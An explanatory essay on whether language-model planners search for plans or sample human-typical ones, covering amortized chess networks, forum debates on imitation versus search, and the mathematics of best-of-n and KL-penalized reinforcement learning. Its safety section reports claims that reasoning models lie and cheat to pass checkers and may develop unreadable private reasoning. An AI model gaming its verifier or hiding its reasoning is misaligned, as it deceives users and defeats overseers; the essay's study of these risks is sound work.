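# Do language-model planners search for plans or sample human-typical ones?

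## The difference between searching for a plan and sampling one

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, and it writes a plan by continuing the user's request. In psychology and artificial intelligence, planning usually means searching: working out several courses of action, estimating where each would lead, and picking the best. It is an open question how far language models' plans come from this kind of search, and how far they are samples of what people would have written. A model with vast knowledge that searches well may find plans that work and that no person would have proposed, whereas one that samples from a model of human writing should mostly produce competent versions of what people already do.

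Suppose the manager of a factory that bakes and freezes bread asks an AI assistant for a plan to cut the electricity bill. Any energy consultant would list LED lighting, repairs to leaking compressed-air lines, better motor controls, a new tariff and solar panels on the roof. Suppose also that a quite different plan would save far more. The factory changes its recipe to a dough that rises slowly in an unheated room. At night, when power is cheap, it freezes the loaves much colder than they need to be, and the stock then keeps the cold store cold through the afternoon with the compressors off. It pipes the compressors' waste heat to the laundry next door, which in return runs its dryers only at night, and the neighbours give up half of the grid connection they share. Few people would offer any of these steps to a manager who asked about electricity, and some of them lose money unless the others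 are in place. (The example is tame by necessity: a plan that somebody can print is a plan that somebody has thought of.)

The factory's plan space is the set of all action sequences open to it, whether or not anyone would think of them. A plan is human-typical if a model of human writing assigns it substantial probability, as it would to the consultant's list. A plan is exotic if it would work but people would rarely or never propose it, like the plan with the slow dough.

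### How a language model comes to write a plan

Today's language models are neural networks: layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths, the weights, change during training. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over a very large body of text, most of it by human authors. At each position the network outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token which really came next gets more probability. Over the whole body of text the algorithm reduces the average of

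−log p(next token | all the tokens before it).

The result is a base model. One run through its layers, a forward pass, yields the probabilities for a single next token. To produce text, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This is sampling, and it makes the probability of a whole plan the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

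p(plan | request) = p(t₁ | request) × p(t₂ | request, t₁) × p(t₃ | request, t₁, t₂) × …

A plan with several unlikely steps is therefore very unlikely as a whole. The sampling loop also never compares one plan with another, so the assistant could write out the consultant's whole list without ever generating an alternative.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), earlier gains in AI came largely from bigger models and more data, while recent gains have come increasingly from further training of the base model and from extra computation at the time of use. Much of the further training is reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more probable. Models use much of the extra computation to write a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before the answer.

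The variety that matters most for planning is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. The model samples completions for a prompt, a fixed function checks whether each one is correct, and the update raises the probability of those that pass. Training seeks the weights θ that make the average of the following quantity as large as possible:

v(x, y) − β · KL[π_θ(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x)]

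Here x is the prompt, y a completion, and v the reward from the checking function, or verifier. π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a reference model, usually the one from which training started. The KL divergence measures how far π_θ has moved from π_ref (in nats, if the logarithms are natural), and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) notes that large-scale RLVR also encourages longer chains of thought. RLVR needs tasks with an automatic check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The bread factory has no such check without a good simulation of the plant or a year of bills.

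### Direct and amortized optimization

Direct optimization begins when the problem arrives. For a situation s it looks for

a* = the plan a with the highest score U(s, a)

by generating candidates and scoring them on the spot. A chess program does this when it unrolls the possible moves and replies from the position on the board, scores the positions it reaches and carries the scores back to the move it has to choose. "Search" is the ordinary word for it.

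Amortized optimization does its work beforehand. Somebody collects many problems sᵢ together with good solutions aᵢ, and trains a function f to map the one to the other:

φ* = the weights φ with the lowest average loss L(f_φ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

where the loss L is a penalty for missing the solution. A new problem then costs only an evaluation of f. The term borrows from accounting, since each later use bears a small share of the large initial cost. Amortized planning is the case in which the function's output is a plan.

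With more computation, the two methods approach different results. A direct optimizer with correct scores and unlimited computing power finds the best plan, however strange, and needs hardly any data. In chess, it needs only the rules. Its practical obstacle is the size of the tree: K options at each of N steps make K^N sequences, so a factory with forty possible measures at each of ten stages has about 10¹⁶ possible plans. An amortized optimizer with unlimited computing power converges on the best possible prediction of solutions like those in its data. If it is trained on consultants' reports, it becomes a near-perfect model of them, in which slow dough appears about as often as consultants recommend it. Real networks also generalize beyond their data, to a degree that only experiment can establish, and a network may learn to search internally if searching is the best way to predict the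 solutions.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well amortization can work in chess. They took the positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days. They then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. In play, the largest network rates each legal move, and the program plays the highest-rated one without considering the opponent's replies. On the website Lichess it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human opponents, which is grandmaster level. Memorized positions cannot explain this, because nearly every new game soon reaches positions absent from the training data.

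Strictly speaking, the program does search one move deep, because it rates all the legal moves and picks the best. A variant that learned to predict Stockfish's move directly, without comparing moves, was weaker. In tests with small networks, it solved 66 per cent of puzzles, compared with 83 per cent for the version that rates moves. Ruoss and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to the variant's less informative training data. The program also consulted Stockfish when its top five moves all looked certain to win, to keep it from playing indecisively. Amortization also had the limits one would expect. Against other programs, the large network was rated only 2299, well below Stockfish. The smallest network's rating fell from 2054 at ordinary chess to 1539 at Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares and so produces openings unlike those in the training data.

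Search made strong networks much stronger. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, the value network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, scored 2418 when it chose the move with the best predicted outcome, and Leela scored 2858 with 400 simulations of search per move. For DeepMind's AlphaZero, the corresponding figures were 1992 and 2470. These engines are hybrids in which an amortized function suggests moves and rates positions, and a search chooses the move.

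People also combine search with habit. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a February 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, describes a slow, computationally demanding system that simulates the consequences of actions and can handle new situations, and a fast one that repeats actions that were rewarded before. In one model that fits several experiments, people search a few steps ahead and then rely on habitual values for whatever lies beyond. The review also reports a dispute similar to one about language models. Some researchers argue that apparently deliberate choices could come from a sophisticated form of habit, while others argue that apparent habit could be planning from mistaken assumptions, and behaviour alone often fits both accounts.

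### Four places where search can happen

Search can influence a language model's plan during training, inside a forward pass, across the tokens the model writes, or in an outside program that calls the model. Evidence about search in one of these cases is only weak evidence about the others.

RLVR is itself a kind of search during training. The model samples several attempts at a problem, the verifier scores them, and the weights shift towards the successful ones. Stockfish's calculations played a similar role in training the chess networks. This search stops when training ends, leaving an amortized function that can reproduce a discovery without repeating the work behind it. For example, a model trained against a simulator of bread factories might recall the slow dough immediately.

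A network could in principle weigh options within a single forward pass, in the numbers passed between layers, before it produces a token. The fixed number of layers limits how many steps such a comparison could take. Ruoss and colleagues raise this possibility for their own networks. When they varied depth and held the number of parameters constant, puzzle accuracy was 55 per cent with two layers and 81 per cent with sixteen, and did not improve with thirty-two. That pattern is consistent with a few steps of look-ahead, but also with many other computations. The phrase "no explicit search" describes only the program around the network, not the computation inside it.

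Writing loosens the limit, because every token the model writes becomes input to the next forward pass. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) converted search trees for board games into text, with candidate moves, the resulting positions and their values. They then trained a model to write out such a tree and its final move in a single call, which they call internal planning. Reasoning models reason in less structured prose, but *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) recovers search trees from that prose too, in the game four-in-a-row. Whether the choice of move depends on the tree is a separate question.

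In what Schultz and colleagues call external planning, an outside program runs a conventional search and uses the model as one component. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) describes the program as controlling the overall search and the model as proposing and evaluating steps locally. For the factory, the program might request ten ways to begin, have the model rate each, request continuations of the best three, and carry on until it has complete plans to compare. The model's probabilities of suggesting different steps are the search's proposal distribution.

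The board-game system of Schultz and colleagues shows how much hangs on that distribution. Their program runs many simulations for each move. A simulation follows promising moves from the current position to one that the program has not yet examined, gets the model's estimate of its value, and passes the estimate back up the tree. The share of attention that a move a receives at the start is

P(a) = (1 − ε) · π(a) + ε / (number of legal moves)

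where π concentrates on the moves that the model rates highest and the small constant ε spreads the remainder evenly. Because of the second term, even a move that the model rates poorly has some chance of a trial. A chess program can afford this, since a position has only about thirty legal moves. Nobody can list everything a bread factory might do, so a search over the assistant's suggestions has no comparable way to reach a step that the assistant never suggests.

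### Procedure and reach

A system can search for a plan or sample one, and either way the plan can be close to what people would propose or far from it. Game-playing programs include examples of three of these four combinations, and language models paired with an external search are an example of the fourth.

| | Human-typical plans | Exotic plans |
|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | Maia, a chess network that predicts human moves | The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues, which predicts an engine's evaluations |
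| **Search** | A tree search over a language model's suggestions | AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with tree search |

Maia's developers trained it on 12 million human games to predict the moves of players at various strengths, so it is designed to produce human-typical output by recall. Where the tree search belongs depends on the suggestions it receives. It compares options and chooses between them, but if every suggestion for the factory comes from the consultant's repertoire, it can only choose the best of the consultant's ideas. A model with more varied suggestions, or a program that keeps requesting more of them, could move the tree search to the right.

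AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, also started from human play. Google DeepMind trained it on thousands of expert games, then had it play thousands more against versions of itself. On move 37 of the second game, it made a move that its own policy network estimated a human would play about one time in ten thousand, according to Envisioning's *Move 37*, a secondary source. Starting from human data evidently did not confine the program to human moves. But self-play had already changed its networks, and the program was also running a search on top of them, so the move alone cannot show how much the search contributed.

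The network of Ruoss and colleagues fits its cell less well, because strong moves aren't necessarily unusual and no one measured how often good players would have chosen the same ones. The evidence is the opinion of chess masters who reviewed its games. They found an aggressive style, with frequent sacrifices for long-term advantage and some strategic ideas typical of recent neural engines, though one of them also found it more enjoyable to play against than a normal engine. Anything inhuman in its play came from Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues think their method is unlikely to produce a player much better than Stockfish. An assistant could learn the slow-dough plan in the same way, if a search during training or an unusually inventive baker had found it first.

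## Arguments from how language models are trained

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text that people wrote, and RLVR rewards it for answers that pass a check. Several writers on AI safety have used these facts to argue about where a model's plans can come from and how far those plans can differ from what people would propose. Most of the arguments appeared as essays on internet forums, and some of the best objections come from readers who disputed them there.

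### Search or imitation

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI that would learn the way brains do, set out one such argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) It has four premises:

1. An AI that founds successful companies or invents new sciences cannot be acting at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work.
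2. Only two explanations work in practice. The AI may have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them, which Byrnes calls consequentialism, or it may imitate what skilled people do.
3. Today's language models owe their abilities almost entirely to imitation.
4. Imitation cannot take an AI far beyond the human data it learned from.

So language models will either stay close to human data or have to draw on search. Byrnes expects them to stay close, and he expects a different kind of AI, built around search, to overtake them. As evidence that search can go further, he cites human history, in which people invented language, science and industry with the brains they already had in the Pleistocene and without outside training data.

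Readers asked how Byrnes could know that there are only two explanations. One answered that in decades of looking, nobody has found a third method that works. Another pointed out that people constantly revise their beliefs after surprises, which seems to be neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues also complicates the argument, because it imitates the chess engine Stockfish rather than people. Byrnes could reasonably attribute its strength to search, since Stockfish searched for the moves. But then a model can "draw on search" without searching when it is asked for a plan, so the argument doesn't establish which procedure the model will use.

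For the third premise Byrnes relies on an earlier essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), where he puts the share of imitation at 99 per cent. He illustrates this with invented numbers for a difficult mathematical proof. A network with random weights would write the correct proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises the probability to 0.1 per cent, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback (which rewards the answers that raters prefer) raises it to 1 per cent, and RLVR raises it to 30 per cent. The contribution of each stage, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the probability grows:

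- pretraining: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156 bits
- feedback from raters: log₂(10⁻² / 10⁻³) ≈ 3 bits
- RLVR: log₂(0.3 / 10⁻²) ≈ 5 bits

On these numbers, pretraining supplies about 95 per cent of the total. Byrnes adds that training on raters' feedback uses far less computation than pretraining, and that RLVR, which uses more, uses most of it to generate attempts and relatively little to change the weights. He concludes that the later training mainly favours some of a model's existing behaviour patterns over others. He allows that this could change if RLVR grows enough, and one reader of the 2026 essay objected that RLVR's share of training was already growing. Byrnes answers such doubts by citing several 2025 papers that play down what RLVR adds.

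Counting bits overstates the role of imitation, however, because most of the 156 bits go towards writing coherent mathematics, which any useful model has to do. Suppose that pretraining had left the slow-dough plan with a probability of 10⁻¹², so low that the base model would in practice never propose it, and that reinforcement learning had then raised it by stages to 30 per cent. Counting bits would still give pretraining 77 per cent of the credit (126 bits of 164). The probability of the successful plan just before reinforcement learning began is more informative.

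### The sealed box

Byrnes defended his fourth premise with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box containing a virtual world. He thinks language models of the present kind could not develop new sciences and technologies there comparable to what humanity has added since 30,000 BC.

Byrnes considers two ways the models could retain the new knowledge. They could keep it as text, in enormous context windows full of textbooks on the new sciences. He doubts that this would work, because models handle large bodies of interlocking ideas poorly when those ideas are in the context but not in the weights. Alternatively, some process could keep updating the weights. That process would have to select which new ideas to keep, and if it kept whatever seemed right to the models, errors would compound over the centuries. It therefore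 needs a standard tied to results, which introduces search. The accumulating updates would also dilute the influence of the original human text.

A reader replied that a perfect imitator of people would invent writing and everything after it, since that is what people did. On this view, an empty box would show that language models are poor imitators, not that imitation itself is limited. Byrnes answered with the case of Joe, who spends a month learning category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. A model can imitate Joe before or after that month, but Byrnes thinks it cannot learn Joe's learning process well enough to apply it to a subject nobody has invented yet.

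Byrnes pursued the point in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Continual learning is learning that accumulates while a system is in use. A person who learns for months changes physically, whereas a trained model with frozen weights would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its temporary activity alone. Byrnes proposes testing this by training a model on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context and asking it questions that go beyond them. He predicts that the model will fail, because understanding has to come in sequence and each forward pass has only a fixed number of layers in which to rebuild it. Eigenvectors, for example, make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices.

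The main objection is that the model can write notes. A forward pass can work out part of an idea and put it into words that later passes absorb quickly, and reinforcement learning could reward the model for writing notes that suit its own early layers. Byrnes replied that notes are just more textbook for the model to read. He compared the process to a relay of intelligent adults who lived before linear algebra was invented, each of whom works on the subject for an hour and passes notes to the next. None of them would have time to master the previous notes and add to them. His opponent conceded that current models would probably fail the test, which nobody had run at the time, but thought that continued scaling might change this. Views within the industry also differ. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has said that continual learning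 may be easier than it seems, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

Even if Byrnes is right that language models are confined to existing concepts, they could still combine those concepts into a great many plans that no person has tried. The slow-dough plan, for example, needs no new science. Each part of it (cold fermentation, heat storage, night tariffs, shared connections) already has a literature, and the plan is exotic because hardly anyone would combine the parts. Byrnes's opponent made a similar point about AI research, where he thinks much of the remaining progress needs little beyond existing fields.

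### The textbook from 2100

Suppose somebody asks a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to make superintelligent AI safe. Would a better language model give a better answer? There is an argument that it would not, and it follows from the pretraining objective. If q is the true distribution of the training text and p is the model's, the average loss is

H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

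The entropy H(q) is a property of the text, so training can reduce only the second term, which is smallest when p equals q. The training text contains many present-day authors imagining what a textbook from 2100 might say, but no actual textbooks from 2100. A model that gets closer to q therefore gets better at writing what those authors would write, with their knowledge and their mistakes. It could still produce a real solution by generalizing wrongly, and there might be an intermediate level of ability at which it can work out the solution but can't infer that no present-day author could have written it. Such accidents should become rarer as the model gets closer to q.

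However, a user doesn't have to sample from the whole distribution, and can instead give the model a context in which a good answer is the likely continuation, such as the opening of an award-winning paper or a report on a pilot project that halved a bakery's electricity bill. The training objective determines what the model should predict only for contexts that occur in the training text, because q(answer | context) is undefined when q(context) is zero. For other contexts, what the model writes depends on how it generalizes. A network that has learned some of the physics and economics behind such reports might write a plan that would really halve the bill.

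The model might also continue the report as fiction. An implausible success described in the context is evidence about what kind of document it is, and an accurate predictor should take that into account. The model might even predict the text as an AI's writing rather than a person's. Advocates of careful conditioning have claimed that it can elicit abilities at the human level and slightly above, which is well short of producing a textbook from 2100.

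A program can also find improbable plans by drawing many answers and keeping the best. A good plan then needs only enough probability to appear among the samples, provided that a verifier can recognize it. The textbook argument is therefore sound for plain sampling from a well-trained base model, but much weaker for systems that add a verifier during or after training. The argument also assumes that the model gets close to q. Almost every prompt is new in its details, so an imperfect model nearly always has to generalize.

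### Predicting people and being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) against the idea that human text caps a model's ability. His premises are that pretraining rewards every improvement in prediction and that predicting a text can be harder than producing it. Someone can write down the product of two large primes, followed by the primes, just by multiplying, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factorize it. A model also has to predict the results section of a scientific paper from the sections before it, while the scientists wrote it after running the experiment. People make mistakes without effort, but a model has to predict which mistake a particular person will make. Yudkowsky concludes that the objective continues to reward ability above the human level. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*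 uses the same reasoning against the belief that a model can't surpass the smartest writers in its training data.

Yudkowsky also draws the stronger conclusion that, because the training task is harder than being a person and different from it, he would find it surprising if the resulting systems thought as people do. Several readers accepted the point about the ceiling but rejected this step. An objective can reward superhuman prediction without any network achieving it, because real networks are limited in size and training. One reader also objected that the essay shows that the training task is prediction, while its title makes a claim about what the trained model is. A comparison with the brain supports this objection. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares the training of language models to predictive coding, the theory that the brain organizes itself by constantly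 predicting its next sensory input. If that theory is right, a system shaped by prediction can end up doing something everyone would call planning.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Nate Soares. A page in its online supplement, *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, imagines an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar as an individual. She does not get drunk in the process. If she did, she would confuse the customers with one another and predict them less accurately, so training that rewarded good predictions would push her away from drunkenness. The example is meant to show that predicting many people takes different machinery from being one of them. People do often predict others by imagining themselves in their position, but the page argues that they can do this because they share a brain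 design, which a language model does not start out with.

Byrnes rejects the comparison of a language model to an actress. In *Foom & Doom 2* he argues that Yudkowsky is thinking of prediction as people experience it, where expecting something is separate from deciding what to do about it. The two are not separate in pretraining, because when the next letter in the text is "a", the algorithm makes the network more likely to output "a" in that context, and that output is the network's behaviour. There need not be a performer who wants to play the part. Byrnes still thinks a trained model does not behave just like a person, because later training changes it and it generalizes in its own way. He refers readers to fictional dialogues by Zack M. Davis. In one, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a speaker observes that deep learning has hit very precise targets, such as fluent English, and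 sees no barrier in principle to training a "good person" function the same way.

A model that can predict something will not necessarily write it when asked for advice. The pseudonymous writer Janus, quoted by a reader in reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, calls predictively trained models simulators because repeated sampling from them plays out the distribution they have learned. A superhuman simulator of energy consultants would still write the kind of list a consultant writes. Its extra ability shows only when it predicts text that records something the author did not have to work out, like the prime factors or the results of an experiment. If the training data include thousands of before-and-after electricity bills, the model may become very good at estimating what a given plan would save. A program could use those estimates to compare hundreds of plans, including some that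 no consultant would think of. Yudkowsky's argument therefore gives more reason to expect superhuman evaluation of plans than exotic suggestions.

### Rewarding whatever reaches the answer

With reasoning models, the argument shifted from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Abram Demski wrote *o1 is a bad idea* (2024) shortly after OpenAI introduced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. He argues that when the earlier GPT-4 answers better after being asked to reason step by step, the improvement presumably comes from the meaning of the steps, because nobody trained the model to prompt itself in cleverer ways. The training of o1, as he understands it, rewards whatever patterns in the reasoning lead to better answers. These include better reasoning, but also odd phrases that happen to steer the network well. Over enough training, the model could in principle develop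 a private language.

Demski concludes that this kind of training gives up a relatively safe target. A system that models human text also learns human concepts, which is why GPT-4, when asked for a plan to make paperclips, does not suggest converting the solar system into paperclips. Demski thinks these concepts are good enough for ordinary use but will fail under strong optimization, much as image classifiers fail on pictures designed to fool them.

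One reader replied to the essay that o1 seems to solve problems partly by backtracking, and that it relies on its pretrained distribution to suggest what to try next when it abandons a line of thought. The candidate ideas would then still come from pretraining, and reinforcement learning would mostly change how the model uses them. The same reader expected large departures from human patterns only where training data are practically unlimited, as they may be for mathematical proofs, and thought that more ambitious goals come with less data. A new mathematical language might also remain readable, since a proof checker would require its steps to be valid. Another reader was less hopeful about readability and mentioned Shinichi Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which very few mathematicians can follow even though it is written in something like mathematical English.

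Others doubted that rewards for final results could teach a model much. If the only feedback on a long project is whether it succeeded, each attempt yields very little information, and a system that gets feedback on every step should learn far faster. This is a serious obstacle for goals that take years, but a much smaller one for proofs or programs that a computer can check in minutes. Chess programs learned superhuman play from little more than the results of games. The reply is therefore stronger for the bread factory, which has no such quick check, than for mathematics.

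Demski is mainly concerned with the reasoning, and strange reasoning need not lead to strange plans. A model could reason in gibberish and still propose an ordinary plan like LED lighting, or reason in plain English and propose a strange one like the slow dough.

### Retrieval and outside checkers

The planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues were more sceptical in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They argue that pretraining gives a model a vast store of approximate knowledge, from which it retrieves something that looks like a plan. For a plan to work, each step must leave the world in a state where the next one is possible, and training a model to predict text doesn't guarantee this. They also hold that a model cannot reliably check its own work, so they recommend using language models to suggest candidate plans and outside programs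 to check them.

RLVR complicates this argument because it trains the model with an outside checker, and the model may afterwards retrieve good plans for problems where no checker is available. That would still be amortized planning, with no guarantee that any particular plan works. But an engineer who only wants to know whether the plans usually work may not need that guarantee, and the claim that language models cannot plan then becomes a claim about how far the retrieval generalizes.

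### Familiar options and dangerous ones

These exchanges are heated largely because of what they imply about danger. Byrnes regards imitation as the safer source of ability, because the people whom the model imitates are mostly not ruthless. A search over possible plans instead returns whichever plan scores highest, so an aim as harmless as keeping someone happy can lead to a plan for drugging that person by force. Byrnes thinks RLVR has already begun to make models more capable but less safe, since it selects for success by any means the checker fails to catch. He mentions reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models did. If language models ever reach superintelligence, he expects it to happen through training that removes what makes them safe today.

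Yudkowsky and Soares are less reassured by imitation. An actress can play kind people convincingly without revealing what she wants, and they think the machinery behind a model's kind words is probably nothing like a kind person. A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* was more optimistic. He thought it more than 50 per cent likely that continued training in good character would keep language models decent as they become better at pursuing goals, but he was less confident about superintelligence.

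Another argument for safety is that an amortized system, having learned its responses from examples, should stay close to them however much computation it gets. This argument depends on what the examples contain and how the system generalizes from them. Human text describes frauds and poisonings as well as energy audits, so a human-typical plan can be a terrible one. But people have seen such plans before and have some idea how to recognize them, whereas neither a manager who receives the slow-dough plan nor anyone the manager might consult has comparable experience.

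### What each argument predicts

Several of these arguments are hard to refute as they stand. If a language model invented a new science, Byrnes could say that it must have used search and keep his either/or claim. That claim could be tested with independent evidence of what training contributed and what the model did to produce the result. The predictions below are interpretations of the arguments that such evidence could test. Only the linear algebra test is in the form an author proposed.

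| Argument | Observations to expect if it is right | Observations that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities come from imitation (Byrnes) | Base models already produce most successful answers now and then, and reinforcement learning makes them frequent. A model that never saw linear algebra in training cannot extend it from textbooks. | Reinforcement learning produces solutions that the base model practically never samples. A model with frozen weights builds on concepts that are new to it. |
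| The textbook from 2100 | Larger base models, sampled plainly, write more convincing human-typical plans but no more exotic ones that work. | Working exotic plans become more common with size alone, without rewards, selection or special prompts. |
| Predictors, not imitators (Yudkowsky) | Models forecast outcomes better than the people who write about them. Inside the network, what is true and what the character would say are represented separately. | Forecasts level off at the ability of the best writers, and the internal processing resembles that of one person. |
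| Rewarding whatever works (Demski) | As training on results continues, the chain of thought gets harder to read, and rewording it without changing its meaning lowers accuracy. | Reasoning stays readable after heavy training, and a paraphrase works as well as the original. |
| Approximate retrieval (Kambhampati and colleagues) | Success falls sharply when a familiar planning problem appears under unfamiliar names, and an outside checker helps much more than self-criticism. | Models solve disguised problems about as well as familiar ones, with no checker to help them. |

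## Mathematical results on how far selection can move a model from human-typical plans

Several of these predictions depend on how often a base model writes a given plan, and on how far selection can raise that rate. Both can be calculated from the model's probabilities. Nobody has measured those probabilities for the bread factory, so the figures for it below are invented, but the formulas apply to any plan.

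### Whole plans and single steps

Suppose the slow-dough plan has ten steps. Seven are ordinary, and the base model gives each of them probability 0.5 once the earlier steps are on the page. The other three (the slow dough, the extra-cold freezing at night and the agreement with the laundry) have probability 0.001 each. The probability of the whole plan is

0.5⁷ × 0.001³ ≈ 7.8 × 10⁻¹²

If independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, or about 1.3 × 10¹¹ here. A program that drew a thousand plans a second would need about four years.

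Now suppose that the program requests one step at a time, and that a reliable verifier approves the right step when it appears. An ordinary step takes two proposals on average and an unusual one takes a thousand, so the expected total is

7 × 2 + 3 × 1,000 = 3,014

The waiting times for the steps add instead of multiplying because the program keeps each approved step. If it sampled whole plans, all ten steps would have to come out right in the same attempt, and a mistake at step nine would throw away eight good steps. Ten more ordinary steps would add 20 proposals to the stepwise search, but they would multiply the number of whole plans the program would have to sample by 1,024.

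The saving depends on recognizing partial progress, and the slow-dough plan is an awkward case. Some of its steps lose money until the others are in place, so a verifier that estimated the savings after each step would reject them. The expected number of proposals rises steeply with the number of unusual steps that have to be right together:

| What the verifier can recognize | Expected proposals |
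|---|---|
| Every step separately | 3,014 |
| Every step separately, except two unusual ones that make sense only as a pair | about 1 million |
| The ordinary steps separately, the three unusual ones only together | about 1 billion |
| Only the finished plan | about 128 billion |

The verifier also has to be very accurate. If the good step has probability 0.001 and the verifier wrongly approves 1 per cent of bad steps, it will approve about ten bad steps for every good one. The chance that all three unusual steps are right is then below one in a thousand. For each of them to be right nine times out of ten, the verifier must wrongly approve only about one in 9,000 bad steps.

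Every long text is improbable, so a low probability alone does not make a plan exotic. Ten ordinary steps have a joint probability of only 1/1,024, and a hundred would be far less probable than the slow-dough plan. It is more useful to compare a plan with ordinary plans of the same length, which in this example are 125 million times more probable than the slow-dough plan. The number of attempts a search needs depends on the combined probability of all the plans that would work, in any wording. If a thousand different exotic plans would each save as much as the slow dough, about 128 million attempts would be enough to find one.

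### Keeping the best of n plans

Best-of-n sampling draws n finished plans and keeps the one with the highest score. It cannot raise the probability of any plan by more than a factor of n, because the plan has to be among the n draws. With n = 1,000, the probability of the slow-dough plan can rise from 7.8 × 10⁻¹² to at most 7.8 × 10⁻⁹.

There is also a limit on how far best-of-n moves the distribution as a whole:

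KL(best-of-n ‖ base model) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. The formula comes from ranking all possible plans by score and giving each one a percentile u between 0 and 1. A random plan is equally likely to fall at any percentile, while the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n plans, which is ln n + (n − 1) × (the average of ln u), and the average of ln u is −1/n.

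Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers had treated it as exact. For a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one, as is usual for long plans. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound with a different proof and extends it to other measures of distance.

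The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of plans, so choosing from a million plans moves the distribution by at most 12.8 nats. Selecting at every step moves it much further, because the divergences of the steps add up. With 5,000 proposals for each of the ten steps and a reliable verifier, there is a 98 per cent chance that the proposals include all three unusual steps when they are needed, and the bound on the total is 75 nats. If the same 50,000 proposals were whole plans, the bound would be 9.8 nats. The gain is smaller in practice. Beirami and colleagues mention that choosing among blocks of text generally gives a similar balance of reward and divergence to choosing among whole responses, with n about ten times smaller.

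### The optimum of reinforcement learning

The training objective for RLVR, introduced earlier, is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. If the reference is the base model p and r(y) is the reward for plan y, the best possible distribution is

π*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as an update on evidence. The base model supplies the prior, exp(r(y)/β) takes the place of the evidence, and π* is the posterior. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out in a few lines, rewrites the objective for any distribution π as

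β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*. Without the KL penalty, the optimal π would put all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward, however improbable they were under the base model.

The formula also shows what it costs to make an unlikely plan certain. Let q be the base model's total probability for some set of plans. The cheapest way to guarantee a plan from that set is to keep the base model's proportions within the set and give everything else probability zero. Each remaining plan then has probability p(y)/q. The ratio to the base model is 1/q throughout the set, so the divergence is exactly

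KL = ln(1/q)

For the slow-dough plan this is 25.6 nats, and the three unusual steps contribute 20.7 of those. Raising the plan's probability to one half would take 12.1 nats.

Whether the objective favours such a move depends on β. Suppose the slow-dough plan earns a reward of 1 and every other plan earns 0. With β = 0.1, the optimum gives the slow-dough plan a probability of only 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. The probability rises to 36 per cent with β = 0.04 and to above 99.9 per cent with β = 0.03. A modest change in the penalty can therefore determine whether the model proposes the plan almost never or almost always.

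A pass/fail reward may give the slow dough no advantage over an ordinary plan such as LED lighting. If any plan that lowers the electricity bill passes, both plans get the same reward, and their probabilities keep the same ratio as in the base model. Reinforcement learning can favour the slow dough only if the reward distinguishes between the two plans, for example by measuring how much each saves.

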